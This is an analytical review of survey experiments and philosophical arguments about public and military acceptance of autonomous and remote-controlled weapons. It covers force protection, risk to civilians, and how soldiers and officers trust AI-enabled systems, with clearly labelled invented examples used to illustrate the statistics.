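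Watkins and Goodwin also looked for what produces the gap. It didn't shrink when people were told that the soldier was following orders. It shrank, but did not disappear, when they were told that soldiers on both sides thought their country was wrong to go to war, protested, and fought only because they were conscripted. Apparently people assume that soldiers agree with the war they are in, and blame or credit them accordingly. Sagan and Valentino, by contrast, found that unenthusiastic conscripts in an unjust war got no more sympathy than keen volunteers (18.5 and 22 per cent, a difference that chance could explain). Their conscripts did not protest, however, and reluctance without protest may not be enough to change how people judge soldiers.

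Eastland and Westria were fictional, so respondents had no national loyalty to either side. Sagan told Stanford News, in *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers who commit*, that he had once thought Americans were too forgiving only of their own military, but now thought they gave moral licence to anyone they saw as fighting on the just side. The experiment supports the idea that a side's cause affects people's judgments even without loyalty. It can't show that loyalty doesn't matter, because the researchers deliberately removed it. They expected Americans to be even more forgiving of American troops.

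Applying these findings to autonomous weapons takes some guesswork, since every soldier in these experiments was human. If the double standard comes from assumptions about what the soldier believes, people might judge the two sides more evenly when a machine attacks than when a soldier does, because a machine has no opinion about the war. But they might instead judge the commander, who does have opinions, and the double standard would remain. A survey that varied both the cause and the type of weapon could test this.

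If a survey question says "your country" and doesn't mention how the war started, many respondents will probably assume that their country is in the right. Some of the apparent effect of which side they are on will then come from their belief that their side's cause is just.

### Russian drones, enemy drones and a Moon mission

Zernova and Rodionova (2025) varied both the side and the degree of autonomy in an experiment reported in *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*. They surveyed Russians online from 27 to 29 March 2023, a year into the full-scale war with Ukraine. They noticed that earlier experiments usually set a state against terrorists, which makes it easy to tell who the villain is, so they chose a conflict between two states.

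Each short scenario described one of eight missions carried out by a human, a remote-controlled drone or a drone with AI. This actor belonged to either the participant's country or the opposing one. The missions included fire attack, air attack, reconnaissance and peacekeeping, with collecting soil samples on the Moon as a non-military comparison. Each of the 1,103 participants read eight of the 48 scenarios, chosen at random.

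Participants then rated the actor from 0 to 10 on its agency (how freely and independently it acted) and its responsibility (how far it was responsible for the act and aware of the consequences). The researchers set a strict threshold, counting a result as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than one time in a hundred (p < 0.01).

| Difference in average rating, on the 0 to 10 scale | Agency | Responsibility |
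|---|---|---|
| Human rated above remote-controlled drone | 3.97 | 5.98 |
| Human rated above drone with AI | 3.07 | 5.67 |
| Drone with AI rated above remote-controlled drone | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Own country's actor rated above the opposing country's | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The effect of side on agency was statistically significant but tiny. Its partial eta squared, the share of otherwise unexplained variation in the ratings that a factor accounts for, was 0.001 (0.1%), compared with 0.334 for the type of actor. The effect of side on responsibility had a p-value of 0.015, which missed the researchers' threshold but would have passed the 0.05 threshold that most social scientists use. The researchers had expected Russians to hold the enemy's side more responsible, but they rated their own side very slightly more responsible. The article's Russian abstract wrongly describes the significant effect as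 one on responsibility, whereas the English abstract and the results describe it as one on agency.

The more relevant result here is the interaction, meaning whether the gaps between human, remote-controlled drone and AI drone changed with the side. Zernova and Rodionova found no significant interaction, with p-values of 0.085 for agency and 0.167 for responsibility. The participants gave nearly 9,000 pairs of ratings, so a large interaction would almost certainly have shown up.

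Neither rating measures acceptance. A person can regard an enemy drone as fairly independent, or their own side's as a dumb tool, and detest either one. The sample was also young (nobody was over 54) and came from a crowdsourcing platform. Citizens of a country at war may be guarded in what they tell strangers about its army. Still, telling people which side an actor belonged to barely changed how much freedom they thought it had, while in the Eastland experiment, telling people who had started the war produced a 41-point gap in whether they called the fighting ethical. The questions were different, so the contrast doesn't prove that a war's cause matters more to people than which side an actor is on, but it is what one would expect if it did.

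### Separating the attack from the machine

Suppose a poll finds that 88 per cent of people consider it unacceptable for an enemy to attack their country's forces with autonomous weapons. Most of them would object to the enemy attacking with any weapon, so the pollster also needs to ask about a remote-controlled attack. To compare the sides, the pollster has to ask both questions about attacks by the country's own forces too.

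A two-by-two experiment uses four versions of one scenario. In an invented example, two countries with equally fair claims to a border are fighting over it. A drone hits a military base and kills ten soldiers. The versions differ only in whose drone it is and in whether a distant operator or the drone itself picked the target. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random, and says whether the attack was an acceptable act of war.

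| Share who accept the attack (invented) | Remote-controlled | Autonomous | Penalty for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own forces attack | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Own side is attacked | 20% | 12% | 8 points |

In the bottom row, 80 per cent reject the attack even when a human chooses the target, and 88 per cent reject it when a machine does. The pollster's 88 per cent is therefore mostly an objection to being attacked, and only a small part is an objection to being attacked by a machine.

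Which side shows the larger penalty for autonomy depends on how the penalty is measured. In percentage points, people mind autonomy more in their own forces. Acceptance falls by 15 points (from 60 to 45) when their own forces attack and by 8 (from 20 to 12) when their own side is attacked, which resembles the pattern in the 2015 poll. But acceptance starts much lower when their side is attacked, and it falls by two-fifths, compared with a quarter when their own forces attack. By this proportional measure, people mind the machine more when it is used against them. The odds of acceptance fall from 1.5 to 0.82 when their own forces attack and from 0.25 to 0.136 when their side is attacked, an odds ratio of 0.55 in both cases. A researcher who used odds ratios would conclude that the side made no difference to the penalty.

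All three calculations are correct. Percentage points show how many people would change their minds, and proportions show what share of the remaining acceptance is at stake. Odds ratios are convenient for statistical models but hard to explain to policymakers. Researchers should pick the measure before seeing the answers, and readers who hear that "people object more when it is their own army" should ask which measure "more" refers to.

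The other difficulty is sample size. The 7-point difference between the two penalties includes the sampling error of all four percentages. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a study needs a standard error of at most 2.5 points, because the difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error.

The square of the standard error is the sum, over the four groups, of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share who accept the attack and n is the number of people in each group. With the invented percentages, the sum is 0.753/n, so each group needs about 1,200 people. A researcher who doesn't know the percentages in advance has to allow for the worst case, in which all of them are near 50 per cent. The sum is then about 1/n, so each group needs about 1,600 people, or 6,400 in total.

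Detecting either penalty alone takes far fewer people, about 170 per group for the 15-point penalty and about 330 for the 8-point one. With 400 per group, a researcher would probably detect both penalties but would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference between them. The researcher might then report that aversion to autonomy "did not depend on the side", when the study was too small to tell.

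Cost is one reason why so few studies separate the two objections. Another is that pollsters mostly want to know what voters think of their own government's policy, rather than of the enemy's weapons. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* points out that existing experiments focus almost entirely on Americans and frequently use terrorists as targets, which may inflate approval. Hardly any respondent can imagine being on the terrorists' side, so such a scenario can't reliably show how people judge a weapon used against their own side.

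The Open Roboethics initiative found a simple way to avoid the problem, which was to have people assume they would be attacked and ask only which weapon they would rather face. Because the attack happens in both cases, a preference for a remote-controlled drone over an autonomous one reflects a view about autonomy. The question doesn't measure how strong that view is, so someone with a faint preference and someone who finds autonomous drones abhorrent give the same answer.

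None of these researchers set out to survey people living under drone attack, so respondents in the bottom row mostly had to imagine it. Americans or Japanese people picturing an enemy drone are likely to think of drones in general, whereas people in Zaporizhzhia know particular ones. A researcher could randomly vary which weapon the city's residents read about, to see if people who have heard the drones care whether a person or a machine is steering them. The survey would still miss residents who have fled, who may have minded most.

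## Measuring how far risk to one's own soldiers changes the answer

An autonomous weapon can replace soldiers who might have died doing the same job, but only the side that uses it gets that benefit. Force protection, or reducing the danger to one's own soldiers, may therefore be one reason people accept such a weapon when their own army uses it. Researchers have looked for this effect by telling people that a weapon would keep their troops safe and by asking supporters for their reasons.

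### Horowitz's American experiment

In the best-known test, a 2016 experiment, Horowitz gave Americans arguments for autonomous weapons. He used a convenience sample rather than a cross-section of the public. Among respondents who read no arguments, 48 per cent opposed the weapons. Others read that the weapons would protect US troops. Horowitz also told some respondents that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives and others that they were not. Among those who read that the weapons would protect US troops and were more effective, 27 per cent were opposed.

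Opposition fell by 21 points, or more than two-fifths, but that comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from protecting troops, because respondents also read different claims about effectiveness. Protection could account for nearly all of the fall or almost none of it. Horowitz could isolate the effect of effectiveness because some respondents read that the weapons were not more effective, so he could compare people who read the same thing about troops. To isolate protection, he would need to compare people who read the same thing about effectiveness, some with the promise of safer troops and some without it. The group that read no arguments can't be used for this, since some of its members may already have assumed that robots keep soldiers safe. The two ideas also overlap, because many people would call a weapon effective if it wins with few losses.

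Carpenter wrote in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that 50 per cent of respondents remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable scenarios. That figure can't describe the group in which 27 per cent were opposed. It is also hard to match to any group whose opposition had fallen, since only 48 per cent were opposed to begin with, strongly or otherwise.

Horowitz left out a scenario in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives because Carpenter had already found that most Americans opposed them. Horowitz wanted to see whether that opposition would survive favourable facts, which would have been strong evidence of its depth. The 27 per cent is therefore closer to a measure of the opposition that remains when nobody makes the case against the weapons than to a forecast of what a public debate would produce. The starting figure of 48 per cent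 has held up rather well, since Gallup found the same share opposed in 2025, on a question about developing the weapons.

### The reasons supporters gave

Supporters of autonomous weapons in Carpenter's survey brought up the protection of troops unprompted, in their own words. *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?* (Carpenter, 2013) first reported this as their most common reason. There were only about 260 supporters, and Carpenter had coded about half of the answers at that point.

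In her later, more detailed analysis for Good Authority, a political-science site, supporters talked about "our troops" and national security, including the fear of losing a robot arms race. Few of them mentioned foreign civilians. Almost nobody suggested that autonomous weapons might commit fewer war crimes than angry or frightened soldiers, though some of the weapons' advocates consider this the best argument for them. Opponents also worried about lives, but mostly those of foreign non-combatants, and "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians" were among the four most common labels for their answers.

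People's stated reasons for an opinion are not always what led them to it, and wanting to protect soldiers is an easy reason to admit to. Still, these answers fit Horowitz's results and suggest that many supporters were thinking only about their own side's casualties. The soldiers themselves mostly didn't share this reasoning, since active-duty respondents were more opposed than civilians.

### Drones with human pilots

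Other experiments on protecting one's own soldiers used remote-controlled weapons. Walsh and Schulzke, in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), gave Americans an invented news story about al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. Respondents were more willing to support an attack by drones than one by paratroopers. In the drone version, respondents read that no US personnel would be at risk, and Walsh and Schulzke attributed the extra support to the public's dislike of military casualties.

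In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) argued that earlier research, including Walsh's own, may have overstated the effect. Leaders don't pick weapons at random, so a person who reads "drones" may draw conclusions about the mission as well as the danger to soldiers. The drones' advantage disappeared in their follow-up.

In *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025) used the Yemen scenario to survey 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany between May and October 2022. All respondents read that al-Qaeda had recently tried to bomb one of their country's airliners and that their government planned to attack the group's bases. Each then read one of five randomly assigned versions of the plan. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated whether their country should go ahead and how likely the attack was to kill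 any of their country's military personnel.

| Plan | Support for the attack | Expected risk of own military deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Paratroopers | 3.77 | 5.07 |
| Drones | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Drones, with a reminder that no personnel would be at risk | 4.06 | 3.46 |

The reminder convinced people that their soldiers would be safer, but support rose by only 0.06, which chance could easily explain. If the five groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that rise runs from roughly −0.12 to 0.24, so the reminder didn't have a large effect on support.

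This doesn't show that Europeans don't care about risk to their soldiers. The researchers varied only a reminder of that risk between the last two rows, and people who read only about drones had already worked out that fewer of their soldiers would die. Lower risk may explain some of drones' 0.23-point lead over paratroopers, but its effect must be small. Even if it explained the whole lead, a one-point drop in expected danger would have raised support by only about a fifth of a point. Most of the lead came from Poland, which borders Ukraine, and Germans showed no clear preference.

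Civilian deaths affected support more than the risk to soldiers did. A fourth group read, in addition to the reminder about soldiers, that drone strikes had often killed civilians, and a fifth read that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists. Support fell by 0.27 and 0.23 standard deviations. Alparone and colleagues also describe the drop for civilian casualties as more than one point, but the standard deviation was a little over 2, so a drop of 0.27 standard deviations is only about 0.6 of a point. Even the smaller figure is far larger than the effect of the reminder about soldiers. But the comparison was uneven, because the paratrooper version didn't mention the civilians that paratroopers might kill.

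Alparone and colleagues suggest that aversion to military casualties may be mainly American, a legacy of Vietnam and later wars, but acknowledge that testing this would require running the same experiment in the United States. They also suggest that people worry less about losses when they think a cause is just, and few causes seem more just to Europeans than stopping al-Qaeda.

They also cite earlier American work by the political scientist Sarah Kreps, in which news that drone strikes might break the laws of war lowered support, while information about military effectiveness made no difference. If effectiveness doesn't change opinion on drones, the promise to protect troops may account for most of the effect in Horowitz's experiment. This is only a hint, because Kreps asked about drones flown remotely by human pilots.

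The kind of weapon matters because replacing paratroopers with a remote-controlled drone takes every attacker out of danger, whereas replacing that drone with an autonomous one protects only its operators. They may be in a bunker near the front, as in Ukraine, or on another continent. Horowitz's and Carpenter's results concern autonomous weapons, while those of Walsh and Schulzke, McDonald and Walsh, and Alparone and colleagues concern only remote-controlled ones. The recent four-country experiment in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* varied the risk of hitting the wrong target and the type of enemy, but not the danger to respondents' own soldiers. The claim that force protection makes people accept autonomous weapons therefore rests mainly on one American convenience sample, plus the reasons supporters gave in the American and Japanese surveys.

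### Whether commanders owe their soldiers the safer weapon

Carpenter treated the wish to protect American troops as self-interest, in contrast to moral concern for civilians. The philosopher Bradley Strawser would disagree. His article *Moral Predators* defends a principle of unnecessary risk, which says that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to deadly danger that the goal doesn't require. By this principle, an officer wrongs a soldier by sending them to defuse a bomb that a robot would defuse just as well. Strawser concludes that armies fighting for a just cause have a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. He sees these aircraft as part of a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" rather than as something radically new (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

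His principle supports autonomous weapons only where they make soldiers safer than remote-controlled weapons would. If the operator is already out of the enemy's reach, replacing that person with software doesn't reduce anyone's physical danger. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) avoids this limit by also counting psychological and moral harm. Drone operators who are physically safe may still suffer from what they have done, and an autonomous weapon would spare them that. One of Carpenter's respondents took the opposite view, writing that without a person watching the destruction, "you are basically washing your hands of the pain".

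The principle applies only "other things being equal", so a commander should choose the means that is safer for their own soldiers if the options are otherwise alike. If the safer one kills more bystanders, they aren't alike, and the commander needs some other way to decide.

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, objects more fundamentally to war in which only one side is safe. It is ordinarily wrong to kill a stranger who has done nothing to deserve it, yet soldiers may kill enemy soldiers who are personally blameless. The traditional justification is that each threatens the other. Kahn (2002), in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, argues that this justification no longer holds when one side can kill without risk, and that war must then become policing, with stricter rules about when to fire and different institutions controlling the decision. Police officers may not shoot a man asleep in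 bed because of the organisation he belongs to, whereas the laws of war allow an army to bomb a barracks at night.

One reply is that armies have long killed from places of safety, with weapons such as artillery and cruise missiles, and few people think each attack needed a police warrant. Kahn could answer that these attacks were part of wars in which both sides took losses. Another reply is that a soldier may kill to defend others. A gunner who shells a town threatens its residents even if he can't hit the drone above him. This argument justifies killing the gunner better than it justifies killing a cook in the same army, who threatens nobody at the moment.

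Kahn's argument applies most clearly to wars in which a rich country attacks people who can't hit back. It has less force in Ukraine, where both armies use drones and suffer heavy losses. It applies equally to remote-controlled and autonomous weapons, so anyone who uses it to reject autonomous weapons should reject most drone strikes too.

### Soldiers' safety against other people's civilians

Strawser's principle does not settle what to do when making soldiers safer makes civilians less safe. Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin argued about this with Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer after Israel's war in Gaza in the winter of 2008–09. Kasher is an Israeli philosopher who wrote the Israeli army's first code of ethics, and Yadlin was then the army's chief of intelligence. Margalit is also an Israeli philosopher, and Walzer is an American who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, a standard modern work on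 the ethics of war.

In *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009), Margalit and Walzer attributed to Kasher and Yadlin the claim that in a just war the safety of "our" soldiers takes precedence over that of "their" civilians. They called this "wrong and dangerous" because it erodes the distinction between people who fight and people who don't (quoted in South Jerusalem's *Ghosts of Gaza*, 2009). Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books that they had never held that view, and that Margalit and Walzer's own norms were "wrong and dangerous".

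Kasher and Yadlin's position depends on who controls the territory. Where a state has effective control, it is responsible for everybody who lives there, foreigners included. Where it doesn't, its army must still try to limit harm to civilians, and Israel had made more than 150,000 warning phone calls and dropped leaflets. But the army need not put its soldiers in "jeopardy" to do this. They argue that a conscript is a citizen in uniform, and the state owes him a justification for every danger it sends him into. If it has warned a terrorist's neighbours and some have stayed, it cannot justify endangering him to protect them.

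Margalit and Walzer thought the point about control was misleading, since an army that controlled a place wouldn't need to attack it. They had imagined Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz, and argued that if Israeli soldiers must take risks to spare the civilians inside, they must do so on any other battlefield. They also argued that warnings aren't enough. Some people are too old or sick to leave, or fear looters, or have nowhere to go, and finding out whether everyone has left will probably put soldiers in danger.

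They conceded that a state has special duties to its own citizens. It may risk soldiers to rescue them, as Israel did at Entebbe, without having to do the same for foreigners. But they wrote that the civilians' nationality is irrelevant when the soldiers themselves create the danger. Lawyers call a version of this view the "as-if" thesis, under which a commander should weigh expected civilian deaths as if the civilians were compatriots. *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* argues against it.

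Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, asked why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a terrorist's neighbour who has chosen not to leave, a question they thought Walzer had never properly answered. They also held that those who hide among civilians bear the first responsibility for the civilians' deaths. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, answered that first responsibility isn't sole responsibility. His best argument uses a rule that Kasher and Yadlin accept, the ban on attacks that cause disproportionate harm to civilians. That rule will sometimes forbid the attack that is safest for soldiers and leave only a more dangerous one, so either soldiers must accept some additional risk or the rule doesn't constrain anything. Walzer admitted that "some risk" gives officers no precise guidance, and thought that philosophers in their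 offices shouldn't try to give any.

Walzer's argument is stronger to the extent that proportionality commits both camps to accepting some risk to soldiers. But Kasher and Yadlin are right that "some" could mean almost anything, and that a conscript is entitled to ask how much.

### An invented raid judged from each side

Suppose an army can send either soldiers or autonomous weapons to destroy a rocket workshop at the edge of an enemy village. Both options will kill the same number of enemy fighters, so the table omits those deaths.

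| Expected deaths (invented) | Attacking soldiers | Villagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid by soldiers | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Raid by autonomous weapons | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Half a death per raid is an average. Over 100 such raids, about 200 soldiers and 100 villagers would die if soldiers were sent, and about 150 villagers would die if autonomous weapons were sent. A pollster could truthfully report that the weapons halve total deaths, or that they raise civilian deaths by half. Sparing the 200 soldiers is force protection. The 50 additional villager deaths result from risk transfer, which means lowering the danger to one's own soldiers in a way that raises it for others.

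The choice depends on how much a villager's death counts compared with a soldier's. If that weight is *w*, the weighted death toll is 2 + *w* for the soldiers' raid and 1.5*w* for the autonomous raid, so the autonomous raid is better whenever *w* is below 4. A mother whose son would be on the raid would probably choose the autonomous one without this calculation, and a villager would probably reject it. If 1,000 people live in the village, the autonomous raid raises the villager's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, and she has no reason to care that it saves two of the attacking soldiers. An enemy fighter in the workshop is no more likely to die in the autonomous raid, but he loses any chance of hitting back, which is Kahn's complaint.

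An outside observer who counts every life equally has *w* = 1 and would send the machines. In their survey of the debate, Bohrer and Osiel attribute this equal valuation to the philosopher David Luban. But counting totals leaves out the fact that the soldiers get all of the benefit, while the villagers bear all of the additional danger without having been asked. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) argue that the crucial moral question about these weapons is whether such a redistribution of risk is fair, and that for some of them it will be. In this raid it looks unfair, at least if fairness means that the villagers should be no worse off than before.

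Kasher and Yadlin would presumably allow the autonomous raid, provided that the army had warned the villagers and the harm to them was proportionate. Walzer might not forbid it either, because sending soldiers would mean losing four of them for each villager saved, and an officer could reasonably think that too many. But Walzer would want the officer to look for another way to do the job.

A third kind of raid may be possible, in which the army's machines move closer, wait longer and hold their fire when in doubt. Suppose the army loses three more machines per raid this way, but expected deaths among villagers fall back to 1. Both camps should prefer this raid to the other two, because no soldier is in danger and Kasher and Yadlin's reason for refusing the extra losses no longer applies. Strawser's principle also properly applies again, because the villagers are no worse off than if soldiers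 had come. In this respect, taking soldiers out of danger should raise the standard of care an army owes to civilians, though an army that is short of machines may disagree.

The sums change again if the enemy has the same weapons. Suppose each army raids the other equally often. With soldiers, each country loses three people for every pair of raids: two soldiers in its own attack and one civilian in the enemy's. With the first kind of autonomous raid, it loses 1.5 people, all civilians. Each country's deaths fall by half, but the risk to its civilians rises by half.

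## Asking soldiers, officers and weapon operators

In Carpenter's 2013 survey, 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons. Opposition was higher among serving personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the forces. It was highest among active-duty troops, although the case for force protection depends on soldiers wanting this kind of protection. One active-duty respondent wrote that "humans are the moral check on military actions", according to openDemocracy. A former service member pointed out that a person might notice that supposed enemy fighters were really a group of children, and thought a machine would not.

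Many civilians who disliked the campaign for a ban wanted to leave the decision to the military. "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person," one wrote, apparently assuming that soldiers would oppose one.

Carpenter's survey gives some evidence that veterans and military families were not keen on the weapons, but very little about serving soldiers. In 2013 about 1.4 million of roughly 240 million American adults were on active duty, so a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population would include about six of them, along with some 90 veterans. Unless YouGov recruited extra soldiers, the active-duty group, which was the most opposed, was only a handful of people. Men were also slightly more opposed than women, and most soldiers are men, so military service may not explain the whole gap.

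As early as 2008, a team with US Army funding surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public about lethal robots. Answers from that time are mostly of historical interest, because the respondents were guessing about machines that hardly anyone had seen.

### Australian trainees who might serve beside the machines

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports an early 2019 survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Nearly all were between 18 and 24, and about a quarter were women. Galliott and Wyatt asked whether they themselves would deploy in a team that used robots on a combat mission.

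Respondents' willingness depended on what the robot could do by itself. Only 3 per cent were at least somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, and 6 per cent when the robot carried out some preprogrammed functions independently. When it could also make preprogrammed decisions to use force within a set area, the share who were at least somewhat willing fell to 52 per cent. With a fully autonomous robot, 42 per cent of navy, 48 per cent of army and 50 per cent of air force trainees were at least somewhat unwilling.

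Weighted by the size of each service, about 47 per cent of the trainees were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Another 13 per cent were fully willing, and the rest were somewhat willing or unsure. Galliott and Wyatt conclude that a "significant majority" would not deploy alongside these weapons, but the unwilling were not a majority in any of the three services, so it would be fairer to call the trainees divided.

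The Ipsos poll of December 2018 found that 59 per cent of Australians opposed autonomous weapons. This doesn't show that the trainees were more favourable than the public, because Ipsos asked about using the weapons in war, and someone could approve of that but not want to be near one.

The trainees also rated how much various benefits and risks mattered to their willingness to deploy. Between 83 and 89 per cent called it important that the machines might reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, so civilians on the receiving side counted for nearly as much as the trainees' own comrades. Less than 12 per cent said the same about reducing harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt regard this as a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. The laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy combatants, but they also protect those who are wounded or trying to surrender.

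Among the risks, 86 per cent of respondents rated targeting accuracy as important, 83 per cent safety, 75.5 per cent loss of human control, and 59 per cent accountability problems. The concern about safety complicates the argument that armed robots protect soldiers. A general may see a robot as a way to keep soldiers out of the line of fire, but a lieutenant who has to walk beside it may also wonder whether it will shoot the wrong people.

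### Dutch defence staff and online civilians

The Australian survey had no civilian group. For *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum gave the same story to two samples. The first was 239 people at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, 149 of them military and 90 civilian staff. The second was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

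In the story, a drone protects a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. It detects a vehicle approaching at high speed, carrying four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. The drone attacks, killing all four people and five children playing near the road. Each respondent read one of three versions, in which the drone was human-operated, autonomous, or autonomous with an added phrase about how it weighed its options before attacking. Respondents then rated statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The table gives the averages, with a range where the two autonomous versions differed.

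| Statement | Defence staff: human-operated | Defence staff: autonomous | Online civilians: human-operated | Online civilians: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drone can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 | about 42 | about 42 |
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 24–28 | about 30 | about 30 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67–72 | 58 | 66–70 |
| The drone is to blame | 23 | 15–18 | 29 | 49–50 |

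People in both samples worried more about the autonomous drone than the human-operated one. Only the defence staff trusted it less, and only they thought it showed less respect for human dignity. Neither group thought one drone had caused more harm than the other, which fits the scenarios, since the same nine people died in every version.

Civilians blamed the autonomous drone far more than the human-operated one, while defence staff blamed it slightly less. The statement they rated was about the drone and didn't mention an operator or a commander, so some defence staff may have blamed the human-operated drone more because they were thinking of its operator. The low ratings from defence staff suggest that most of them didn't think a drone could be blamed.

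Verdiesen and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples directly. They recruited the defence staff by asking about 40 military personnel to pass the survey on, and 227 of the 239 respondents were men. Comparing versions within one sample is safer, but 32 more defence respondents completed the basic autonomous version than the human-operated one, as Verdiesen notes in her thesis, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons* (2020). Some people who had expected a survey about autonomous weapons may have given up when they got an ordinary drone. If so, those who completed the human-operated version may have had different views to begin with.

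The defence staff attributed more thought, goal-setting and free will to the autonomous drone than to the human-operated one, even when the story included nothing about the autonomous drone's reasoning. Verdiesen, a major in the Dutch army, had expected military personnel to see an autonomous weapon as a tool like any other.

### Officers surveyed since 2023

Senior officers will have to decide whether to use such weapons, a decision that trainees and headquarters staff may never face. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed nearly 100 officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American forces pick their generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled military technology in a war against a major power, from 1 (strongly distrust) to 5 (strongly trust). Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including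 its purpose, its accuracy, the degree of human supervision and the expected casualties.

Officers' trust fell sharply when the technology worked autonomously in lethal operations. It rose when humans supervised the system, when it rarely misidentified targets, and when it spared civilians, protected friendly forces and helped the mission. Compliance with international law also raised trust, regardless of the prospects of success. A lack of oversight lowered trust even when officers read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. Gallup, by contrast, found that the American public's support rose when other nations had built the weapons first, but it asked about developing the weapons rather than trusting them.

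One officer accepted civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. Under that rule, the officer would use the machines in the hypothetical raid on the rocket workshop. Another officer required more than 95 per cent accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 university students training to become officers. They were more trusting than the war college officers, and more willing to work with systems that misidentified targets more often, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. Views therefore differ within the military. Neither sample represents the American forces as a whole, and the war college officers' 800 or so ratings come from the same hundred people.

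He has since applied this kind of experiment to AI that helps with strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that trust in this AI also depends on technical performance, operational results and oversight.

*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, by Turunen and Keinonen, surveyed 134 officers on the general staff course in Finland, which shares a long border with Russia. The officers were surveyed between 2023 and 2025, and most had ten to fifteen years of service. Many insisted that a human must remain responsible for lethal force. But by autumn 2025 most thought the armed forces should use AI as widely as possible, and argued that restricting it to routine data collection would give the enemy the advantage.

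Turunen and Keinonen conclude that the officers strongly support AI for demanding military tasks as long as there is a "human on the loop". The Pentagon classes weapons supervised in this way as autonomous. But in their comments, the officers wanted humans to have the last word, which is closer to "in the loop". None of the six statements the officers rated described a weapon that picks its own targets, so the survey shows their enthusiasm for military AI but not their views on autonomous weapons.

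### Why many soldiers are wary

Doubt about whether the machines will work is best supported by the evidence. Lushenko randomly varied accuracy and trust changed with it, and the Australian trainees ranked accuracy and safety as the top risks. None of these researchers measured whether anybody had experienced an equipment failure, so their work can't establish whether soldiers learn such doubt that way. The gap between the war college officers and the students fits that idea, but the two groups also differ in age, and the Australians had their doubts before most of them had commanded anything.

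There is also experimental evidence that professional norms affect trust, since the officers trusted a system more when its use complied with international law. The Dutch dignity ratings and the comments by Carpenter's respondents and the Finnish officers also suggest that these norms matter. But few Australian trainees cared about harm to enemy combatants, which suggests that the norms protect some people more than others.

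There is less evidence that soldiers fear being blamed for the machine's mistakes. The war college officer who wanted 95 per cent accuracy worried about having no human to hold accountable, and the Finns wanted a human to be responsible, which is nearly the opposite of trying to avoid responsibility. The Australian trainees rated accountability as less important than losing control. But soldiers may be reluctant to admit such a fear in a survey, so its absence from the answers doesn't prove much.

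The same caution applies to the suspicion that soldiers dislike machines that might replace them. The Australians ranked job displacement among the least important risks, and only a third considered new jobs and skills an important benefit. But pride in doing the job may still matter to soldiers who don't fear for their careers. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) use the same survey to examine respect for military work, and whether trainees would rather oversee a robot or carry out the mission themselves.

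### Following advice from a machine

The evidence so far covers what people say about a weapon they are not using. An officer in a war room more often has to decide, perhaps in a hurry, whether to act on a machine's recommendation, and what people do then can differ from what they say they accept.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser, randomly assigned, was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a fictional war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians but no soldiers (6 million deaths) to saving all the soldiers but no civilians (4 million deaths). Each cadet chose an option, received a written recommendation from the adviser to minimise total deaths, and chose again. The adviser then recommended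 minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadets made a final choice.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and 28 of those 30 changed it again after the second. The 30 included 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot (49 per cent) and 10 of the 21 advised by the human (48 per cent). Yet cadets with the robot often said they distrusted it. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Cadets were sometimes just as rude about the human adviser, whom one called an idiot. Another couldn't remember who the adviser was.

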